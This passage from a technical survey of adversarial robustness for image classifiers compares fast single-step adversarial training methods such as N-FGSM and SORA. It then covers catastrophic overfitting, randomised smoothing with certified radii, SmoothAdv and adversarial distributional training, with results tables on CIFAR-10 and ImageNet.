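de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, and not as part of the attack. The attack then starts from the noisy image, so there is no reason to keep the total change within $\epsilon$ of the original. N-FGSM, short for Noise-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Draw $\eta$ uniformly between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ for every colour value, and add it to the image.
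2. Take a full FGSM step of $\epsilon$ from the noisy image.
3. Update the weights on the result, without clipping it to the budget.

A colour value can therefore end up as much as $3\epsilon$ from where it began. The test budget is still $\epsilon$.

Clipping undoes part of the attack. Without it, a step of $\epsilon$ moves the image by an average of $\epsilon$ in the attack's direction. Clipping reduces this average to $0.75\epsilon$ with noise up to $\epsilon$. With noise up to $2\epsilon$, it would reduce the average to $0.5\epsilon$, and the perturbations in the training images would be mostly noise. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues at $\epsilon = 8/255$, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop grew as the noise increased.

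The table compares N-FGSM with GradAlign on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Clean and AutoAttack accuracy are averaged over three seeds.

| Budget | GradAlign clean | GradAlign AutoAttack | N-FGSM clean | N-FGSM AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 85.23% | 53.99% | 84.56% | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 81.69% | 44.11% | 80.36% | 44.36% |
| 10/255 | 77.73% | 35.72% | 75.81% | 36.73% |
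| 12/255 | 73.46% | 28.66% | 71.03% | 30.45% |
| 14/255 | 67.87% | 22.93% | 66.49% | 25.08% |
| 16/255 | 61.66% | 18.40% | 62.86% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign at small budgets. From 10/255 to 14/255, it is one to two points more robust, but its clean accuracy is one to two points lower. It takes a third of the time GradAlign does, because its only extra work is drawing random numbers. It avoided the collapse at 20/255 and 24/255, though by 24/255 its clean accuracy had fallen to 40.16% and its robust accuracy under PGD to 15.3%.

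### What the sizes imply

The size of an N-FGSM perturbation follows from the same calculation. Noise uniform between −2 and 2, in units of $\epsilon$, has a mean square of 4/3, and the step adds 1. If the noise in one value does not affect the sign of its gradient, the root-mean-square change is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac43+1}=\sqrt{\tfrac73}\approx 1.53.$$

N-FGSM perturbations are therefore about 50% larger than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM does not collapse. The table below compares the settings from the three papers. All the networks are PreAct ResNet-18s with a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

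| Noise | Step | Clipped | Root-mean-square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $\epsilon$ | no | $1.00\epsilon$ | 0.00% |
| none | $0.875\epsilon$ | no | $0.88\epsilon$ | 45.35% (best checkpoint) |
| up to $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | yes | $0.82\epsilon$ | 44.01% |
| up to $\epsilon$ | $1.25\epsilon$ | yes | $0.89\epsilon$ | 46.06% |
| up to $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | yes | $1.00\epsilon$ | 0.00% |
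| up to $\epsilon$ | $1.25\epsilon$ | no | $1.38\epsilon$ | 49.68% |
| up to $\epsilon$ | $1.5\epsilon$ | no | $1.61\epsilon$ | 0% |
| up to $2\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | no | $1.53\epsilon$ | 48.12% |

The size explanation fits the first five rows, where training works below $1.00\epsilon$ and fails at $1.00\epsilon$. It does not fit the last three rows, because training also works with changes of $1.38\epsilon$ and $1.53\epsilon$. De Jorge and colleagues raised the same objection.

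The size explanation also fails if we measure distance from the point where the trainer computes the gradient instead of from the original image. By that measure, RS-FGSM with a step of $\epsilon$ still moves only $0.82\epsilon$, because clipping shortens the step, but N-FGSM moves the full $\epsilon$, as far as plain FGSM.

Every row is consistent with the idea that training collapses when the step is too long, and that noise raises the limit. Without noise, training is stable with a step of $0.875\epsilon$ but collapses at $\epsilon$. Unclipped noise up to $\epsilon$ raises the limit to between $1.25\epsilon$ and $1.5\epsilon$. De Jorge and colleagues also found that lengthening the step without adding noise always led to collapse, and that stronger noise allowed longer steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were probably right that RS-FGSM works at 8/255 mainly by shrinking the perturbation,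 but shrinking does not fully explain how noise can stabilise training. Noise alone is not enough, because training on noisy images without an attack gave no significant robustness against larger attacks.

### The FastAT Benchmark

These papers use similar training recipes, but many later ones do not, so *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than 20 fast methods in one codebase. Every method trains the same network for 100 epochs with no extra data, a budget of 8/255 and three seeds. Each uses label smoothing, which softens the correct labels, and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. The final network is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy unless marked otherwise.

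| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 |
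| PGD | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 |
| PGD, no weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 17.04% ± 0.08 |

The benchmark supports the claim that N-FGSM matches GradAlign with about a third of the compute. The two are equal within the margin of error on CIFAR-10, and GradAlign may be slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM is clearly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, where GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training.

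Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or exceed PGD training. N-FGSM does so only against PGD without weight averaging, which is an unfair comparison because the single-step methods all use weight averaging. N-FGSM trails PGD with weight averaging by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes less than 30% of the training time. Some other single-step methods come closer. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions, is the best of them on CIFAR-10, reaching 50.10% in 2,937 seconds, but it scores only 14.41% on CIFAR-100. LIET, which removes label information during training, does well on both, with 49.99% on CIFAR-10 in 2,605 seconds and 26.64% on CIFAR-100.

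Plain FGSM scores 37.28% here rather than zero because the selection rule can keep a checkpoint from before the collapse. This partly hides catastrophic overfitting, but the overfitting still shows up as variation between seeds. RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 has a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 points, which is consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%.

### Whether noise prevents the collapse or delays it

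The evidence suggests that RS-FGSM delays collapse. At 8/255, it was stable in the 30-epoch runs of de Jorge and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 46.08% and a standard deviation of 0.18 points, but it was not stable in the benchmark's 100-epoch runs. (The main text of de Jorge and colleagues lists 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as a failure of RS-FGSM, but their table contradicts this.) In one of their comparisons, both methods eventually failed, but plain FGSM had collapsed by epoch 16, while RS-FGSM did not collapse until at least epoch 22.

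N-FGSM does much better on CIFAR-10. It did not collapse under a longer schedule at 8/255, although its robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end of training. This gradual decline is ordinary overfitting to the training images, which also affects PGD training.

How much noise N-FGSM needs depends on the network, the data and the budget. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, de Jorge and colleagues had to increase the noise to $3\epsilon$ at a budget of 12/255. With a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, they needed noise of $4\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a shorter step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. The stability of plain FGSM also depends on the network. With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it remained stable at 8/255, with 44.0% robust accuracy, but collapsed at 10/255.

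The results on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues report that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%, while RS-FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM reached 17.12%. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat the run with other seeds because of the computation required, so chance may account for the difference.

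### Two explanations from 2026

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. The experiment used the FGSM entry from the benchmark. At 12 moments around the collapse, it compared the current weights with their running average and evaluated networks along the straight line between the two. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along these lines. On the lines measured after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% from one end to the other. Because the robust and collapsed weights were about equally good at the training task, gradient descent did almost nothing to reverse the drift.

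The running average of the weights stayed at 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the event. This led to the safeguard mentioned in the first section, in which the trainer resets the weights to their average when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. The safeguard is sensitive to timing. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, and the same run ended at 7.94% under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%. The reset does little for plain FGSM, which reached only 38.34%, because its average eventually drifts too. Four successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

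*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to it. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger that reveals the correct label, so the network no longer has to resist it. All three of the paper's RS-FGSM training runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 collapsed. The final network had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD.

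To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues penalised the part of the perturbation that images of the same class have in common. With this penalty, RS-FGSM remained stable and ended with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is indirect evidence, because a penalty can stabilise training for other reasons. One of their measurements also fits the theory poorly. The perturbations for different classes were distinct before the collapse and overlapped after it, whereas a trigger that reveals the label should differ between classes. They respond that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

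They also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and that penalising these weights kept all three runs stable, with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The weight-drift experiments suggest that the problem is spread more widely through the network. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised robust accuracy on held-out images from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two studies used different budgets and attacks, so both observations could be correct.

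The backdoor comparison may explain why strong noise helps. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on a dataset made "unlearnable" by a small, tailored change to each image, which works like a trigger. The network classified only 13.58% of clean images correctly. Adding uniform random noise to the training images raised this to 94.22%. N-FGSM's noise may mask FGSM's weak triggers in the same way, but this experiment did not involve adversarial training.

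### SORA: adapting the length of the step

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, argue that the fixed step length is a large part of the problem. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had overfitted to certain step lengths, an effect they call epsilon overfitting.

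Their method, Second-Order Adaptive (SORA), shortens the step when the loss surface bends. Suppose the slope of the loss along the attack's path falls to a fraction $v$ of its initial value over a step of length $\alpha$. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, after a distance of $\alpha/(1-v)$. SORA replaces $\alpha$ in this formula with a constant and caps the result:

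$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big).$$

At a budget of 8/255, the cap is 16/255, or 0.063. If $v$ is 0.9, the loss is nearly linear and the cap applies. The longest step is 0.04, about 10/255, if $v$ is 0.5, and about 5/255 if $v$ is 0. The trainer estimates $v$ as a running average over earlier batches, using gradients it already computes, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. For each colour value, it then adds uniform noise up to $\epsilon$ and takes a step of random length between 0 and $\alpha^*$, without clipping the result to the budget.

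On CIFAR-10, $\alpha^*$ stayed at the cap for almost the whole run. At the cap, the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{1/3+4/3}\,\epsilon$, or $1.29\epsilon$, so SORA also avoids the collapse with perturbations larger than plain FGSM's.

SORA's advantage is clearest on data that the earlier methods weren't designed for. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM with its published settings. Clean accuracy was 84.88% for SORA and 74.86% for N-FGSM. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, where SORA had 18.56% and N-FGSM had 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

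An ablation of SORA on PathMNIST tested the random step length and the adaptive limit separately. The full method had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 45.35% without random sampling of step lengths and to 17.23% without the adaptive limit. On this dataset, nearly all of the benefit came from adapting the step length, although the ablation did not test SORA without its random start.

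## Gaussian noise with and without an attacker: smoothed classifiers

RS-FGSM and N-FGSM combine noise with an attack. Training on noisy images without an attack is also possible, and takes little more compute than ordinary training. There is no good evidence that this protects a network against worst-case changes if no noise is added at test time. It works much better if noise is also added at test time and the classifier returns its most common prediction over many noisy copies of each image. This method, called randomised smoothing, guarantees that no change below a certain l2 size can alter the prediction. Including an attack in the training as well improves the guarantee. In one matched comparison on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of images with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 from 43% to 53%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

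### Training on noise alone

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, added Gaussian noise to the first layer of a network during training and removed it at test time. They did not draw the noise at random. Instead, they used a formula that approximates how it spreads through the later layers, so that each output $Y_i$ becomes a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$. With $n$ classes, correct class $k$ and target outputs $y_i$, the loss is

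$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu_i)^2-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq k}P(Y_k>Y_i).$$

The second term rewards weights for which the correct class usually wins despite the noise.

They attacked small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and found that more training noise made the networks more robust on both datasets. They describe the result as similar to adversarial training, but their PGD plots compare the method only with an undefended network. They compare it with adversarial training only on clean MNIST accuracy. The text also doesn't give PGD's budget or number of steps, so the claim of similar robustness is poorly supported.

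Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used stability training, which penalises a network for changing its prediction when noise is added:

$$L(f(x),y)+\gamma\,D\big(f(x),f(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $D$ is the cross-entropy between the two predictions and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also added noise at test time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on MNIST and 100/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested the classifier against l-infinity PGD and the l2 Carlini–Wagner attack over a range of perturbation sizes, averaging gradients over the noise. The noisy classifier did slightly worse than TRADES, a form of adversarial training, against small perturbations and better against large ones.

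When Li and colleagues set the noise to zero, the network was vulnerable, so they concluded that the test-time noise is essential. They do not claim that stability training alone gives robustness, and they point to an earlier defence that relied on training with Gaussian noise, which Carlini and Wagner later showed to be ineffective. De Jorge and colleagues report a similar finding.

Noise training fails in this way because a network can be right on nearly every noisy copy of an image and still be wrong in small nearby regions that an attacker can find. Taking a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies makes these regions mostly harmless, because a region that few copies fall in has little effect on the result.

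### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a precise guarantee. Take any base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

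Suppose the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an l2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In practice, researchers usually set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With a noise level of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9 on the top class's probability, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. The earlier bound of Li and colleagues gives 0.52 for the same probabilities.

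The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave, given only that it picks the top class for 90% of noisy copies. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst possible $f$ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$, placed so that exactly 90% of the original cloud is on the correct side. After the move, the top class keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

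For a change of size 0.5, this is $\Phi(1.28-1)=0.61$, still a majority. It reaches one half at 0.64.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius is exact. The three-input classifier from the first section has a score of 0.4 and weights with a Euclidean length of 3.74. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ gives the score a standard deviation of 0.374, so the classifier is right 86% of the time. The formula then gives a radius of 0.107, which is the true l2 limit.

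Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the network assigns that class to 90,300 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.90. Even if it assigns that class to all of them, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8 times the noise level, so no image can get a radius of 1.0 with $\sigma=0.25$.

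The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate under heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained without an attacker, on images with Gaussian noise at the level they used for certification.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote

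Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added one. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for a change that fools the smoothed classifier rather than the base network. If $F(x)_y$ is the probability that the base network gives the correct class, the attack maximises

$$-\log\,\mathbb E_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big]\qquad\text{over}\qquad \|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

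SmoothAdv averages the correct class's probability over noisy copies before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. The more obvious target, $\mathbb E_\eta[-\log F(x'+\eta)_y]$, is the average loss over noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. Under one candidate change, the correct class has probability 0.99 on one copy and 0.02 on the other. Under another, it has probability 0.40 on both. The first change has the higher average loss, 1.96 against 0.92, but its mean probability is 0.505, so the correct class still wins. The second change, which scores higher under SmoothAdv's target, lowers the mean probability to 0.40, so the attack succeeds.

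The attacker estimates the gradient with $m$ noise samples. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of the correct class on copy $i$,

$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_i\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_i).$$

The attack gives little weight to copies that the network already gets wrong and concentrates on those whose votes it still has to change. Averaging the gradients of the loss would weight all copies equally. Li and colleagues tested their defence with that kind of average, which Salman and colleagues report is not effective for attacking smoothed classifiers. Li and colleagues may therefore have overestimated their defence's empirical robustness, but their certified results are unaffected.

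For each training image, SmoothAdv works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ samples of Gaussian noise.
2. Run $T$ attack steps on the image, using the same noise samples at every step to estimate the gradient.
3. Add each noise sample to the attacked image, and train the base network on all $m$ results.

The attack budget rises gradually over the first ten epochs. Each image needs about $m(T+1)$ pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with one in noise-only training. With $m=1$, the training image is the original image plus noise plus an attack computed at the noisy point, which is the same structure as in N-FGSM.

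Attacking the base network at the original image and adding noise afterwards gives lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Salman and colleagues tested this with two attack steps and one noise sample, so SmoothAdv's advantage does not depend on averaging over many samples.

### What the attacker adds

SmoothAdv does not change the certification procedure. This makes the comparison with noise-only training unusually reliable, because a weak attack or masked gradients cannot inflate certified accuracy.

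The table compares the networks of Cohen and colleagues with SmoothAdv networks on CIFAR-10. Both are ResNet-110s trained with one noisy copy per image. SmoothAdv training used ten-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5. Each column gives the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one in the column heading.

| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
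|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 75% | 64% | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 65% | 55% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 63% | 54% | 45% | 37% | 31% | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Noise only | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 10% |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 47% | 41% | 36% | 31% | 27% | 20% | 14% |

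At the two lower noise levels, SmoothAdv's gain over noise-only training is largest at large radii, which require an almost unanimous vote. With a noise level of 0.25, a radius of 0.75 requires the base network to classify 99.9% of an image's noisy copies correctly. Noise-only training achieved this for 27% of images and SmoothAdv for 43%.

The match is imperfect because Salman and colleagues changed the number of training epochs on CIFAR-10. They kept it the same on ImageNet, where they used one noise sample and attacks of one or two steps. The ImageNet table shows the best network of each kind for each radius, and both use the same noise level.

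| Radius | Noise level | Noise only, clean | Noise only, certified | SmoothAdv, clean | SmoothAdv, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 65% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 55% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 55% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% | 42% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 42% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 44% | 9% | 35% | 17% |

These figures come from 500 test images, so each has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Salman and colleagues picked the best of several SmoothAdv networks at each noise level but had only one baseline network, which slightly favours SmoothAdv. The gains of seven to nine points at every radius in the table are too large and consistent for these two effects to explain.

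On CIFAR-10, training with SmoothAdv made networks harder to fool as well as easier to certify. Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack networks trained only with noise, taking 128 noise samples per gradient. Under this attack, those networks kept less accuracy than the SmoothAdv-trained networks are guaranteed to keep.

More noise samples and more data improve the results further. With eight samples and a training budget of 1.0, the CIFAR-10 network with a noise level of 0.25 had 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 74% clean accuracy. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised the best certified accuracy at that radius from 58% to 63%.

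Too large a training budget lowers accuracy. With one noise sample and a budget of 2.0, clean accuracy at the same noise level fell to 53% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 46%. A few of the other settings produced networks with about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

### The price of a certificate

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours on one graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies and reached 65% accuracy, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the vote close on purpose and so force the classifier to abstain, even within the certified radius.

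Fewer samples can still give useful certificates. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 takes a hundredth of the work and reduces the largest possible radius, reached when all copies agree, from 3.8 to 2.5 times the noise level.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a formula. They treat the network as linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread its outputs, and sample from an approximation to the resulting class probabilities. This makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices and does not require training on noise. However, their certificate is harder to trust than one from direct sampling. Its confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the error of the approximation itself. They also justify treating the network as linear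 for small noise, whereas noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a length of about 14 on CIFAR-10.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which offers deterministic guarantees by limiting how quickly a network's output can change, raises a different objection. Smoothing cannot rule out certifying an image falsely, and even a 0.1% chance may be too high for security-critical uses. On 10,000 images, that rate would allow up to ten false certificates on average. Reducing the chance to one in a million takes only about 2.4 times as many samples for the same margin of error, although *LipNeXt* says a lower error rate would need many more. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on the chosen error rate.

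Noise also lowers clean accuracy, as the tables show, and more noise lowers it further. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the noise hides detail in the image. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable at higher noise levels, so the trade-off should be milder at high resolution.

The guarantee also holds only within an l2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities under Gaussian noise cannot certify anything beyond it. An l2 guarantee implies an l-infinity guarantee with a radius smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images against l-infinity changes of 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The standard budget of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. Their best network at radius 1.75, which they pre-trained on ImageNet, certifies 25% of images and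 has a clean accuracy of 54%. Small adversarially trained networks typically have 50% to 58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but without a guarantee.

Other noise distributions can certify robustness to other sets of changes. Li and colleagues showed that Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ gives a certified l1 radius of $-\lambda\log(1-p_A+p_B)$, which is about $1.6\lambda$ when $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise that certifies robustness to larger changes in some directions than in others.

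### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress in smoothing comes from removing the noise before classification. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images cleans each noisy copy before it goes to an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one with a denoiser in front. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a ready-made diffusion model and a pre-trained ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, so it needs neither noise training nor an attacker.

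Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found a weakness in this approach. If the true noise is $\sigma\varepsilon$ and the denoiser estimates it as $\sigma\hat\varepsilon$, the classifier receives

$$x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

The error left after denoising can make the image unlike anything in the classifier's training data. To prepare the classifier for the most harmful errors, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw Gaussian noise, adjust it with a few PGD-like steps to raise the classification loss after denoising, and train on the denoised result. They report the best certified l2 accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

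The strongest reported l2 results from smoothing therefore still use adversarial training, although its target has changed. SmoothAdv attacks the image and then adds random noise, whereas Hedayatnia and colleagues leave the image unchanged and let the attacker choose the noise.

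## Drawing perturbations from an adversarial distribution

PGD training finds one harmful change for each image and trains on it. Other methods model a distribution of harmful changes and train on random draws from it. One such method, Adversarial Distributional Training (ADT), is designed to resist worst-case attacks. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was about two points higher than that of PGD training, but less than one point higher than that of a better-tuned version.

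Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), from September 2026, aims instead at probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under random noise. Compared with PGD training, PAT raised this chance under strong noise from 77.03% to 80.62% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. The paper credits its weighting of the samples, but the weights are so nearly equal that they probably don't explain either change.

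### Why the worst distribution collapses to a point

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, argued that training on a single attack can overfit to that attack's pattern and explores too little of the allowed set. They replaced the worst change to each image with the worst distribution of changes:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{p_i}\;\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big],$$

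where every $p_i$ must stay within the perturbation budget. On its own, this changes nothing. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the worst change. If three changes give losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, always choosing the first gives an expected loss of 2.0, and any mixture gives less. The problem is then ordinary adversarial training again.

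Dong and colleagues therefore added a reward for spread, the entropy $H(p_i)$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\max_{p_i}\;\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i).$$

If the distribution can take any shape, the best one gives each change a probability proportional to $\exp(L/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the three changes in the example get probabilities of 54%, 44% and 3%. The second change is almost as harmful as the first, so training now uses it almost as often. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the distribution again concentrates on the first change.

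### Three ways to represent the distribution

Nobody can compute the ideal distribution for a deep network, so Dong and colleagues tried three approximations.

The explicit version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value of every image. A random draw is

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no draw can exceed the budget. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, values of −1, 0 and 1 for $r$ give changes of 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2 levels. Because $\delta$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the trainer can improve both by backpropagating the loss through each draw. It takes seven steps per image, averaging over five draws at each, which makes training about five times slower than with PGD.

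The second version trains a generator network that takes an image and outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with one draw per image. What the generator learns from one image can help with others, so each image needs less computation. In the third version, the generator takes the image and some random numbers and outputs the perturbation itself. This allows distributions of almost any shape, but their entropy can't be calculated exactly, so the trainer maximises a lower bound on it.

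### ADT against PGD training

Dong and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and $\lambda=0.01$. The last column gives the union accuracy over FGSM, PGD at two step counts, a momentum attack, a Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack on the network's internal features.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
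| ADT, explicit | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| ADT, generator for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
| ADT, generator for the change | 88.00% | 52.28% | 49.81% |

The explicit version gained 2.3 points of union accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. It gained 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on SVHN. It also led by 1.9 points under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so masked gradients probably don't account for the gain.

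Better tuning of the baseline removed most of ADT's advantage. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on a slightly larger network, using a published recipe with early stopping and a well-chosen weight decay. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.20% for PGD training and 55.01% for the explicit version of ADT. The two generator versions reached 54.58% and 54.43%, leads small enough to be due to chance. Part of ADT's original advantage may therefore have come from reducing ordinary overfitting, which early stopping also does. The tests did not include AutoAttack, and the explicit version used more compute than the PGD baseline.

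Some evidence suggests that the spread of the distribution matters. When Dong and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in the second version, larger values generally gave higher entropy and better robustness, but robustness fell when $\lambda$ was too large. The network, the generator and the number of steps stayed the same, so this comparison comes closer to testing randomness itself than most papers in this field do.

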